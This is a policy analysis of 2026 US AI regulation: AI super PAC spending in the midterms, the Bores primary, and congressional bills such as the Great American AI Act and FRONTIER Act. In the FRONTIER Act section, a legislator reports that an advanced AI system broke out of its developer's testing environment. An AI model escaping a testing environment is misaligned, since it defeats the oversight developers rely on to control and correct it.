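Audit requirements could strengthen the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, because an audit is harder to reuse than a document, which a company can send to many states at almost no cost. If Illinois and Massachusetts set different tests for an auditor's independence, or required audits to cover different questions, a developer might have to pay twice for much the same work. States could avoid this by accepting one another's auditors and reports.

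In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a commission to write voluntary safety standards, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. The register includes standards for auditors' independence and integrity, CIO Dive reported. Developers could use one auditing firm throughout the country if other states recognised California's register, but a separate register in every state would create the duplication that the industry fears.

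Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the two bills. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework". OpenAI was therefore willing to support a state that moved ahead of the others, at least when the new standards were voluntary.

The stronger objection to the Massachusetts proposal is that one state would decide for the whole country. Crowell & Moring note that the existing laws apply to any developer whose models are available to users in the three states, which in effect means every major frontier developer. A Massachusetts law with a similar reach would make all of them pay for frequent evaluations, even if the other 49 states had no AI laws. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the evaluations are worth the cost, not on how many states have AI laws.

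Both companies also have Congress in mind. Lehane expects matching state laws to make it easier to pass a national one, which would probably be about as strict as Illinois's. If Massachusetts or another state passes stricter rules, Anthropic and its allies can ask for more before they accept preemption, and developers that dislike those rules have a new reason to want a federal law. In September, OpenAI endorsed the California bills, along with two others on children's chatbots and biological threats, and called on Congress to set mandatory national rules for advanced AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

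## The 2026 primaries and midterm elections: what the money bought

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026, and the two AI networks spent more on his race than on any other. He lost the Democratic primary in June. On 3 November, Democrats won majorities in the House and the Senate, as Cameron reported in *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (2026).

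AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats during the campaign, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). That figure comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Outside groups spent $3.69 billion on all congressional races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), and the AI money equals about 2 per cent of that total. About a third of the AI money went into the Bores race.

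### The Bores race

Bores, a former employee of the data company Palantir, entered the race in October 2025 to succeed Jerry Nadler, the retiring representative of New York's 12th congressional district. The district covers the centre of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the party's primary usually decides who represents it. Bloomberg reported that by 19 February 2026 Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million on television advertisements and messages attacking Bores. Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic arm of Public First Action, was spending an initial $450,000 to support him.

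Leading the Future eventually spent about $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First's network spent about $15 million for him. Two other groups supported him. You Can Push Back, a super PAC launched by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules, spent at least $285,000. In the campaign's last days, Jobs and Democracy PAC bought television time, newspaper advertisements, digital billboards and a $3,330 billboard on a truck, according to Tech Influence Watch's *Recent expenditures*.

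One of the early advertisements against Bores argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), a report by NPR. NPR discloses that Anthropic is one of its funders. But Curi reported in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (2026) that the networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided the subject of AI across nearly 50 races.

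Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won the primary on 23 June with 39 per cent of the vote. Bores came second, and Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, was a distant third. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Lasher told "the two big AI companies" in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of them. He won the seat in November.

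Lasher's line and Rogelberg's headline both simplify who paid. Anthropic had barred the use of its gift in elections, OpenAI denies giving to either network, and Larsen's super PAC had no known connection to either company.

### Why Bores lost

Leading the Future set out to defeat Bores, and he lost, but the network did not claim credit. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto told Axios only that it would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

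Supporters of AI regulation argue that the attacks helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode AI, said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat in Congress (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). NPR also judged the advertising had mainly raised his profile.

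Calvin's account is plausible but hard to test. Little-known candidates often gain support as voters learn their names, even if nobody attacks them. Bores also benefited from about $19 million in spending in his favor, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him. His rise could have come from the backlash, from the advertising that supported him or from ordinary campaigning.

The simplest explanation for the result is that Lasher was the stronger candidate from the start. Rogelberg reports that Lasher was expected to win, and he had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, whom he had once worked for. Voters who cared about AI also had little reason to prefer Bores, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supported a moratorium on new data centres and promised to pursue much the same AI policies.

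Both networks fell short. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million, but the seat still went to a supporter of the RAISE Act. Public First could not claim, as it had wanted to, that it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion", in the words of Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress.

Kovacevich thinks the networks were partly sending a message to other politicians. In his view, Leading the Future was warning that it would target anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input, and Public First was promising to support anyone who did. Consistent with this, Leading the Future attacked the RAISE Act's main sponsor and left a co-sponsor alone. A cautious legislator might conclude that she can safely co-sponsor such a bill but should let someone else lead it. Public First's promise is also expensive to keep, since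 it spent $15 million on Bores and could not do the same for many candidates.

Republican legislator Doug Fiefia won his race for the Utah state Senate on the same day as the New York primary. The White House had pressed him earlier in the year to drop an AI transparency bill, and he had campaigned against money from AI super PACs and technology "oligarchs".

### Why the spending totals differ

News reports' figures for AI spending on the Bores race range from $1.55 million to more than $29 million, mostly because they count spending up to different dates and by different groups.

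| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $1.55 million | Bloomberg | The two networks' first spending, as of 19 February |
| $21.3 million | Sledge | The two networks, for and against Bores, from FEC records |
| More than $23 million | WYSU | Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, from FEC filings |
| About $27 million | Rogelberg | Leading the Future and all the AI groups that supported Bores |
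| More than $29 million | WYSU | AI and technology groups generally |

Leading the Future's $8.1 million and Public First's $15 million add up to about $23 million. White's tracker also counts Larsen's super PAC and Guardrails Alliance, which brings total spending to about $27 million. Nearly $19 million of that supported Bores, the same figure given in the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Bores said his opponents had spent more than $10 million, which is higher than the filings show for Leading the Future.

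Sledge's figure is lower than WYSU's even though both cover the same two networks, and repeated filings may be part of the reason. The tracker lists six digital advertising purchases for Bores of exactly $294,142 each, all dated 15 or 17 June. These may be separate purchases, but if some were the same purchase reported twice, an analyst who removed the duplicates would reach a lower total.

National totals vary for similar reasons. When NPR updated its report in mid-July, OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks political money, had counted $43.3 million in AI super PAC spending on congressional races. Leading the Future's network accounted for $23.5 million of that. Sledge found that the two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries by late October. White's figure of $79 million is larger because it covers the whole campaign and includes AI groups outside both networks.

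Public First says it spent over $63 million. White's $79 million cannot include all of that, because Leading the Future had already spent $23.5 million by July, leaving at most $55.5 million for every other group. Public First is probably counting work that the tracker leaves out, such as campaigns in state races and policy advertisements. For example, its $15 million July campaign for Republicans promoted Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida. Leading the Future also funded a PAC that supported Donalds, and a count of congressional spending would exclude both efforts.

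Adding up the committees' own reports also risks counting money twice. Leading the Future gave $10 million each to its party committees, Think Big and American Mission, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). That $20 million appears as spending by Leading the Future, and again when the party committees buy advertisements with it. Totals based on independent expenditures avoid the problem because they count only the advertisement purchases.

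### Other primaries

Both networks had strong records in the primaries. After the New York vote, CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won. Two had not yet faced voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman from Illinois, had lost. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

Public First's money may have mattered most in North Carolina's 4th district, where it spent $1.6 million on advertising to help Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat. She led the March primary by just over 1,000 votes before a recount and kept the nomination. Axios wrote that the money had "likely helped" her (*OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026)). The margin was small enough that the advertising could have decided the race, as could almost anything her campaign did.

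In Texas, Leading the Future had spent only on Republicans by the spring, although it presents itself as bipartisan. Its Republican arm accounted for more than three-quarters of AI super PAC spending on the state's congressional races through mid-March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

The network also promised $1.5 million for three Republicans in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. Their districts were reliably Republican, but all three faced primary opponents, and Fox News reported that outside money could decide those races. Safe seats can have close primaries, so spending in them isn't always a way to collect easy wins. But two of the three already had Trump's endorsement, which probably helped them more than the advertisements did.

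### The general election

The two networks largely stayed out of close races in the autumn. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign-finance experts told him that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan.

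Among close races, it spent the most in South Carolina, where it supported the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the network's spending on Graham at $4.8 million. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), published the morning after the vote, put all AI money for Graham at nearly $4.1 million, including her primary runoff. The lower figure probably predates some late filings.

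In North Carolina's 1st district, Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help the Republican Laurie Buckhout win her primary. In the general election, Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her, and she lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis.

Public First had its best result in Colorado's 8th district, where it spent $600,000 against Republican representative Gabe Evans. Evans lost to Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who had sponsored Colorado's AI Act of 2024. Larsen's super PAC had spent $977,000 to help Rutinel in the primary. His victory puts a sponsor of a major state AI law in Congress, after Public First failed to get Bores elected. But Democrats took three House seats from Republicans in Colorado that night, so Evans might well have lost even without any AI money.

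The Republicans Public First backed had mixed results. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won an unexpectedly hard race against the independent Dan Osborn. Public First's network had spent only $263,000 on Ricketts, all in the primary, while the crypto network Fairshake spent $13.5 million against Osborn in the general election. In Alabama's 2nd district, Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques in the Republican primary. He won the nomination but lost in November to the Democrat Shomari Figures, even though the district had been redrawn to favour Republicans.

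Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, backed losing Republicans in the Senate races in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas. Headlines about defeats for "AI super PACs" often include its losses, although the group is not part of the Leading the Future or Public First networks.

### Why win rates mislead

Ten of the 17 congressional candidates that Public First backed won. This figure, like Leading the Future's 25 primary wins, gives close races and safe ones equal weight. A committee can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. Those gifts may earn some goodwill, but they do not show that the committee's advertising changes votes.

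Fairshake, whose methods Leading the Future copied, is the best example. Its spokesman claimed victory in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 per cent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was a favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost.

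White's *Election results* counts a general election race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or leaning toward one party. Twelve such races with crypto or AI money had a declared winner by the morning after the vote. Five of them involved Leading the Future or Public First.

| Race | Network's aim | Amount | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: elect Graham | $4.1 million | Lost |
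| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future: help Buckhout in her primary | $509,000 | Lost |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First: defeat Evans | $600,000 | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: help Ricketts in his primary | $263,000 | Won |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First: help Marques in his primary | $960,000 | Lost |

Leading the Future won neither of its two races, and Public First won two of three. Public First looks less successful by money spent than by races won. It spent $863,000, or 47 per cent of its spending in these races, on the winning side and $960,000 on the losing side.

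Including the Bores primary, the networks' most expensive race, changes the ranking, and leaving it out makes Public First's record look better. If Bores's defeat counts as a win for Leading the Future, that network spent $8.1 million of $12.7 million, or 64 per cent, on the winning side. Public First's share falls to 5 per cent because it spent $15 million on Bores. Public First still won more of its races, with two out of four against one out of three for Leading the Future.

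The networks' record also depends on whether primary wins count as successes. Buckhout, Marques and Ricketts all won the primaries in which the networks helped them, but two of the three will not be in Congress. These races are too few to show that either network is good at winning close elections. Several other contests were still undecided on 4 November, including Montana's 1st district, where Leading the Future's Republican arm had spent $590,000 on Aaron Flint.

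White found that crypto and AI groups together spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But $64 million of the losing money was crypto money spent in a single race, the Ohio Senate election, so these totals are weak evidence about AI money.

### What voters thought about AI

Few voters considered AI their most important issue. In a June survey by Echelon Insights (2026), 1 per cent chose AI as their top issue and another 3 per cent chose it second, while 46 per cent put the cost of living first or second. Blue Rose Research, the firm of the Democratic pollster David Shor, found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan reported that AI came last among the reasons people gave for their vote, at 1 per cent (Mills, *AI barely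 drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

Exit polls seem to contradict this. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their choice. The results differ mainly because the questions did. People who must pick one issue usually pick prices or the economy, but when asked about data centres alone, they can call them one of several major factors. Voters also connect data centres with prices, because many blame the centres for higher electricity bills, as Brookings, a Washington think tank, has noted.

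Opposition to data centres rose from 49 to 61 per cent between two Annenberg polls in 2026, PBS News reported. On election day, voters decided 41 local ballot measures related to data centres, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures to restrict data centres or express opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for data centres and other developments.

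These votes are the most direct evidence of what people wanted, because no candidate's party or personality affected them. But the places that held them had their own local disputes and may not represent the country. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between how Democrats and Republicans in these places voted. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre near them but mostly voted for Republican candidates, so even a strong opinion was often not enough to make people change parties.

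Democrats probably benefited somewhat from the anger over data centres. Those who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken hard lines on them, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). The climate advocacy group Climate Power published a poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026), but the group had an interest in that result.

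Democrats who put data centres at the front of their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The magazine suggests that Democrats could no longer stand out by opposing data centres because candidates of both parties had turned against them. Democrats may also have used the issue more in places where their party was already weak, which would produce the same pattern even if the advertisements won them votes.

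### What the results mean for AI regulation

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The results support Altman's remark more than Public First's, because candidates backed by Public First also lost. Stan, citing Fortune's tally of the closest races, reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost.

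Party explains most of these outcomes. Democrats won all but Nebraska of the 12 competitive races that White listed on 4 November. A donor who backed the Democrat in every race that had one would have had an almost perfect record, whatever the candidates thought about AI. Graham lost in South Carolina, but Republicans also lost Senate races in Texas, Iowa and Kansas, where Leading the Future was not a significant spender. Her defeat is therefore weak evidence that voters punished her for taking AI money.

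Anger about data centres is also weak evidence of how voters view preemption. Townspeople who vote against a data centre are worried about electricity, water and land, and may never have heard of SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The White House had promised to leave state laws on data-centre infrastructure alone, so a person could oppose data centres and still accept its plan to override state rules on frontier models. The polls suggest a broader distrust of the industry, however. When Buchanan asked voters which industries Democrats should crack down on, AI companies and data centres ranked alongside health insurers and drug companies. A politician who votes to exempt AI companies from state law would have to explain that vote to a distrustful public.

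The networks' advertisements did little to clarify what voters wanted. A candidate who wins after a campaign about healthcare has no mandate on AI, even if an AI super PAC paid for the advertisements.

Candidates who campaigned openly for AI regulation provide better evidence. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat, won Michigan's Senate race after calling AI the most important issue of the campaign. He wants a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence. Rutinel and Lasher also won after supporting state AI laws. Their victories show that candidates can support AI regulation and still reach Congress, in some cases despite money spent against them. They do not prove that the position wins votes, because all three ran as Democrats in a very good year for their party.

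Leading the Future's strategy depends on legislators fearing it. White argues that Fairshake has lost much of its power over members of Congress now that Sherrod Brown has won the Ohio Senate race, despite the $64 million the crypto industry as a whole spent to stop him. Leading the Future had less power to lose, and Bores's defeat will still worry some legislators. But the group finished the campaign with just over $20 million in cash, less than a third of what it said it had at the start of the year.

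The network may have gained more from its quieter spending on candidates in safe seats. Most of them would have won anyway, and they will now vote on AI bills knowing who supported them. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that wants less money in politics, told NPR that such spending helps decide "who is at the table" when Congress writes legislation. That influence would show up in how those members vote on preemption and what they ask for in return, rather than in win rates.

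## June to December 2026: Congress moves from a freeze on state laws towards a federal minimum

In June 2026 two House members proposed binding federal rules for frontier developers, which the 2025 moratorium had lacked, in exchange for a three-year bar on state laws about building AI models. They were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In July they narrowed the bar to three subjects. In November Trahan proposed a federal minimum that states could exceed.

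### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on 4 June as a discussion draft, which members of Congress circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had led her to support the bill.

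Much of the 269-page draft concerned schools, research and the labour market. Its rules for frontier developers borrowed heavily from state laws. Like SB 53, it would have made companies with more than $500 million in revenue publish and follow a safety framework, with the same deadlines for reporting incidents. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

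The main addition was a system of independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would need a licence from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Every six months, an IVO would have checked whether a developer had followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough to control catastrophic risks. An Illinois auditor has to check only whether the developer followed its framework.

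In exchange, Section 121 would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could have kept generally applicable laws, common-law claims such as negligence, and laws on how people use or deploy AI. The bar would have expired after three years. CAISI's authority would have expired at the same time, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Congress would therefore have had to renew the federal system just as the states regained their powers.

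### Would the draft have overridden the three frontier laws?

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said that the draft "would not override" the recent California and Illinois laws. A Q&A from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) says instead that the draft would "federalize" California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and would "preempt" a California law on training data and part of another on watermarking AI content.

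As Roll Call noted, the draft does not make the distinction that the two verbs suggest. Section 121 would have applied to all five laws in the same way. "Federalize" describes what Congress would have put in their place. Developers would still have had to publish safety frameworks, but under a federal law that California could not strengthen. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal duties.

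The draft defines "development" to include training and fine-tuning a model, and also "evaluating and deciding, prior to deployment", whether the model meets safety thresholds for release. The California, New York and Illinois laws require developers to publish how they make that decision, so the draft would have blocked the central part of each law for three years.

Some state provisions might have survived, because the draft protected state laws on activities that occur "upon or after the deployment" of a model. If thieves stole the weights of a model that was already on sale, a state could have argued that its requirement to report the theft concerned a deployed model. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise expected the preemption clause to affect the three frontier laws most, and warned that many other state laws do not clearly separate development from deployment.

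### Who objected, and to what

Brad Carson of Public First Action, speaking again for his other group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" and complained that the draft would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. He was right about laws on model development, because the draft would have barred states from going further than Congress for three years. ARI had already begun advertising in Massachusetts to press Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

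Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) criticizes the distinction between development and deployment. It argues that all the core safety work happens during development, when a company chooses training data, fine-tunes the model and adds safeguards. A state that could regulate only deployment would have to deal with a biased or dangerous model after the company had built it.

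ARI also brought union leaders, civil rights campaigners and child-safety advocates together at a press conference against preemption. They feared that a bill about catastrophes would remove protections against more ordinary harms. MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress* describes a letter in which more than 200 state legislators from 42 states made the same case. A Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican led the effort. The signatories feared losing laws on models trained on copyrighted works or child abuse images, and on systems that discriminate against workers or homebuyers. They also expected technology companies to use a vague clause in court to challenge laws that Congress had not meant to preempt.

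The legislators overstated their case when they wrote that the draft would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework" to replace them. The draft offered no substitute for state laws on copyright and discrimination, but for catastrophic risks it proposed audits more demanding than any state's.

The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors for taking catastrophic risk seriously, but wanted a national standard to "protect at least as much as it preempts". The technology trade group NetChoice supported the effort in general but disliked the "aggressive auditing regime", which it thought could expose trade secrets. The White House had also been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

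The draft's basic exchange suited OpenAI well because it resembled the company's federal blueprint from two days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that Sam Altman was meeting congressional leaders that week.

### Anthropic's condition and its Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic responded on 10 June. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that the company asked Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Anthropic explained what it meant by "rigorous" in its Advanced AI Framework, published the same month.

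The framework deals with four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and AI research done by AI, which could speed up the other three. Its duties would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

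Anthropic (2026) proposes that these companies:

- publish a safety framework, certify each year that they have followed it, and publish a risk report at least every six months
- report critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days
- give an independent evaluator access to their best models and unredacted documents, and let the evaluator publish its disagreements
- protect their models against theft, with regular tests of their defences
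- pay penalties that rise with repeated violations and with worldwide revenue.

The framework also addresses the risk that a company hiring its own examiner could choose the most lenient one. Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases.

The document is less definite about how to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic wants governments to have some way to "block or deter" the model's release, but presents options ranging from fines to bans on new releases. An agency might impose these itself or have to ask a court. The second half covers society's defences, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiles of respirators, and money to repair old software in hospitals and water systems.

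The framework is more specific about preemption than Anthropic's February announcement of its donation. Under its proposal, Congress should preempt state law only if the federal rules meet or exceed "the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, Congress should override only state rules on the particular tasks it takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators. Courts should resolve doubts in favour of the states, and complying with the federal rules should not protect a company from ordinary lawsuits.

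This is a demanding standard, which Anthropic based on its own framework. Because the framework lists several ways to stop a dangerous model, the "strongest measures" seem to include a power to ban new releases. The June draft failed both parts of the test because it included no such power and blocked state laws on all AI models, including those that pose no catastrophic risk.

### Bullock's case against a bill he mostly liked

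Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who wrote the most detailed assessment of the draft, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI proposed so far but wanted Congress to reject it as written.

Bullock began with an example of what can go wrong without a framework. On 12 June the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock took no position on whether the model was dangerous, but he objected that officials had improvised with powers designed for other purposes and given the company no proper hearing.

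He then argued that only the federal government could build the expertise that serious regulation would need, and that it should start before an emergency because this would take years. Illinois, for example, requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards, but hardly any exist for frontier AI, and the state gave no agency explicit power to write them. Developers also choose and pay their auditors. Auditors who cause trouble may lose customers to more lenient ones, so Bullock expects audits to get worse over time. Under the draft, CAISI could have written detailed rules and taken away the licences of poor auditors.

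The same is true of safety frameworks. Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing what Bullock describes as a "barebones" document, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. The Commerce Department could have set a minimum standard of quality, but it is less certain that it would have, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

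Bullock weighed these benefits against the breadth of Section 121. Courts often judge a state law by its effect rather than its label. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law barred the state from doing. By the same reasoning, a state law aimed at chatbot operators might count as regulating development if operators could comply only by retraining a model. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override Colorado's replacement for its AI Act and a Texas law on AI systems that produce child abuse material, and might override many laws on children's chatbots.

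*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply on the newsletter Out of Control, argues that Bullock ignores the word "model", which the draft defines as a set of numerical weights and distinguishes from the products built with it. Few companies train models, but a very large number build products. An operator can make a chatbot safer for children with output filters, parental controls and human review, without retraining the model. Texas does not allow its attorney general to seek penalties over a system that nobody has deployed, so its law does not regulate development in the draft's sense.

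The reply is persuasive about chatbots and most of the Texas law. It is less persuasive about companies that adapt an existing model, because the draft counts fine-tuning as development, and a firm that sells hiring software may well fine-tune someone else's model. The reply also doesn't address Bullock's main objection, which concerned the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as AI became more powerful and its risks harder to deny. Those laws would probably cover frontier models, and both writers agree that the draft would have blocked such laws.

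Bullock suggested changing the draft to preempt only state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports, and to replace them with federal rules on the same subjects. Most of the draft's critics in AI safety could accept that.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan largely followed that advice. On 23 July they and the same four colleagues introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It kept the draft's rules for frontier developers and left the chapters on schools, work and research for later. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

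The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides companies into three tiers, and companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI | Publish and follow a safety framework; commission a compliance audit every year; register with the government; normally report every three months on risks from models used inside the company |
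| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI | Hire an IVO for continuing assessment |

A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion on a powerful model but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, where it would need neither a framework nor an audit. Anthropic's framework would cover the same laboratory if it spent more than $1 billion a year, because a company has to meet only one of the two tests.

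The government could also raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If better training methods let companies build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

**Safety frameworks.** Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would review them every year. A developer would have to explain how it decides whether a model is too dangerous to release or use internally, and how it protects the model from theft. The requirements are meant to address frameworks as thin as xAI's.

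**Independent verification.** An IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry before getting a licence. It would examine a very large developer's unredacted records and report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain what it would do about any weakness, and the IVO would have another seven to give its opinion of that plan. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

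IVOs apply an unusual standard, under which precautions are "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO could pass a model that it thinks has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people, or ten expected deaths, if it also thinks the model will speed up the development of medicines that save thousands. Two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, because the benefits and risks of a new model are both hard to estimate.

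Bullock had complained that a developer could ignore an IVO's advice under the June draft, and the July bill only partly solves this. It penalises a company that refuses to hire an IVO, denies it access or fails to respond to its report, but does not directly require the company to carry out the IVO's recommendations. But if an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

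IVOs would have a reason to be frank about risks. The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence.

**Emergency orders.** The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including one that a company uses only internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, so the Secretary could restrict a model for about four and a half months before having to justify the restriction again. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, but it could usually challenge only a final order in court.

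This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on that ground. The rule appears to respond to episodes like the withdrawal of Fable 5, though it might not have prevented that one. An administration could still use export controls by describing its purpose as keeping a hacking tool from foreign nationals rather than averting an imminent catastrophe.

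**Penalties.** Breaking the transparency or verification rules could cost $1 million per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million. The maximum penalty is $10 million a day, for defying an emergency order, and people who do so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. State attorneys general who opt in would receive reports and could sue under the main provisions. But if the US Attorney General sues over the same violation, the state must stand aside while that case continues, even if the federal government puts little effort into it.

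### Section 9 and the states

Section 9 forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosing how they manage catastrophic risks
- audits and verification by third parties
- reporting safety incidents to government.

States may still enforce generally applicable laws, regulate companies that deploy or use AI, protect children from harm, and set rules for their own agencies. Laws on hiring, deepfakes and children's chatbots would mostly remain in force. The July bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower chapter, but Section 9 preserves state whistleblower protections.

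The bill would take away a few of the states' powers, far fewer than the draft would have. But Section 9 has no end date, while the draft's bar on state laws would have ended after three years.

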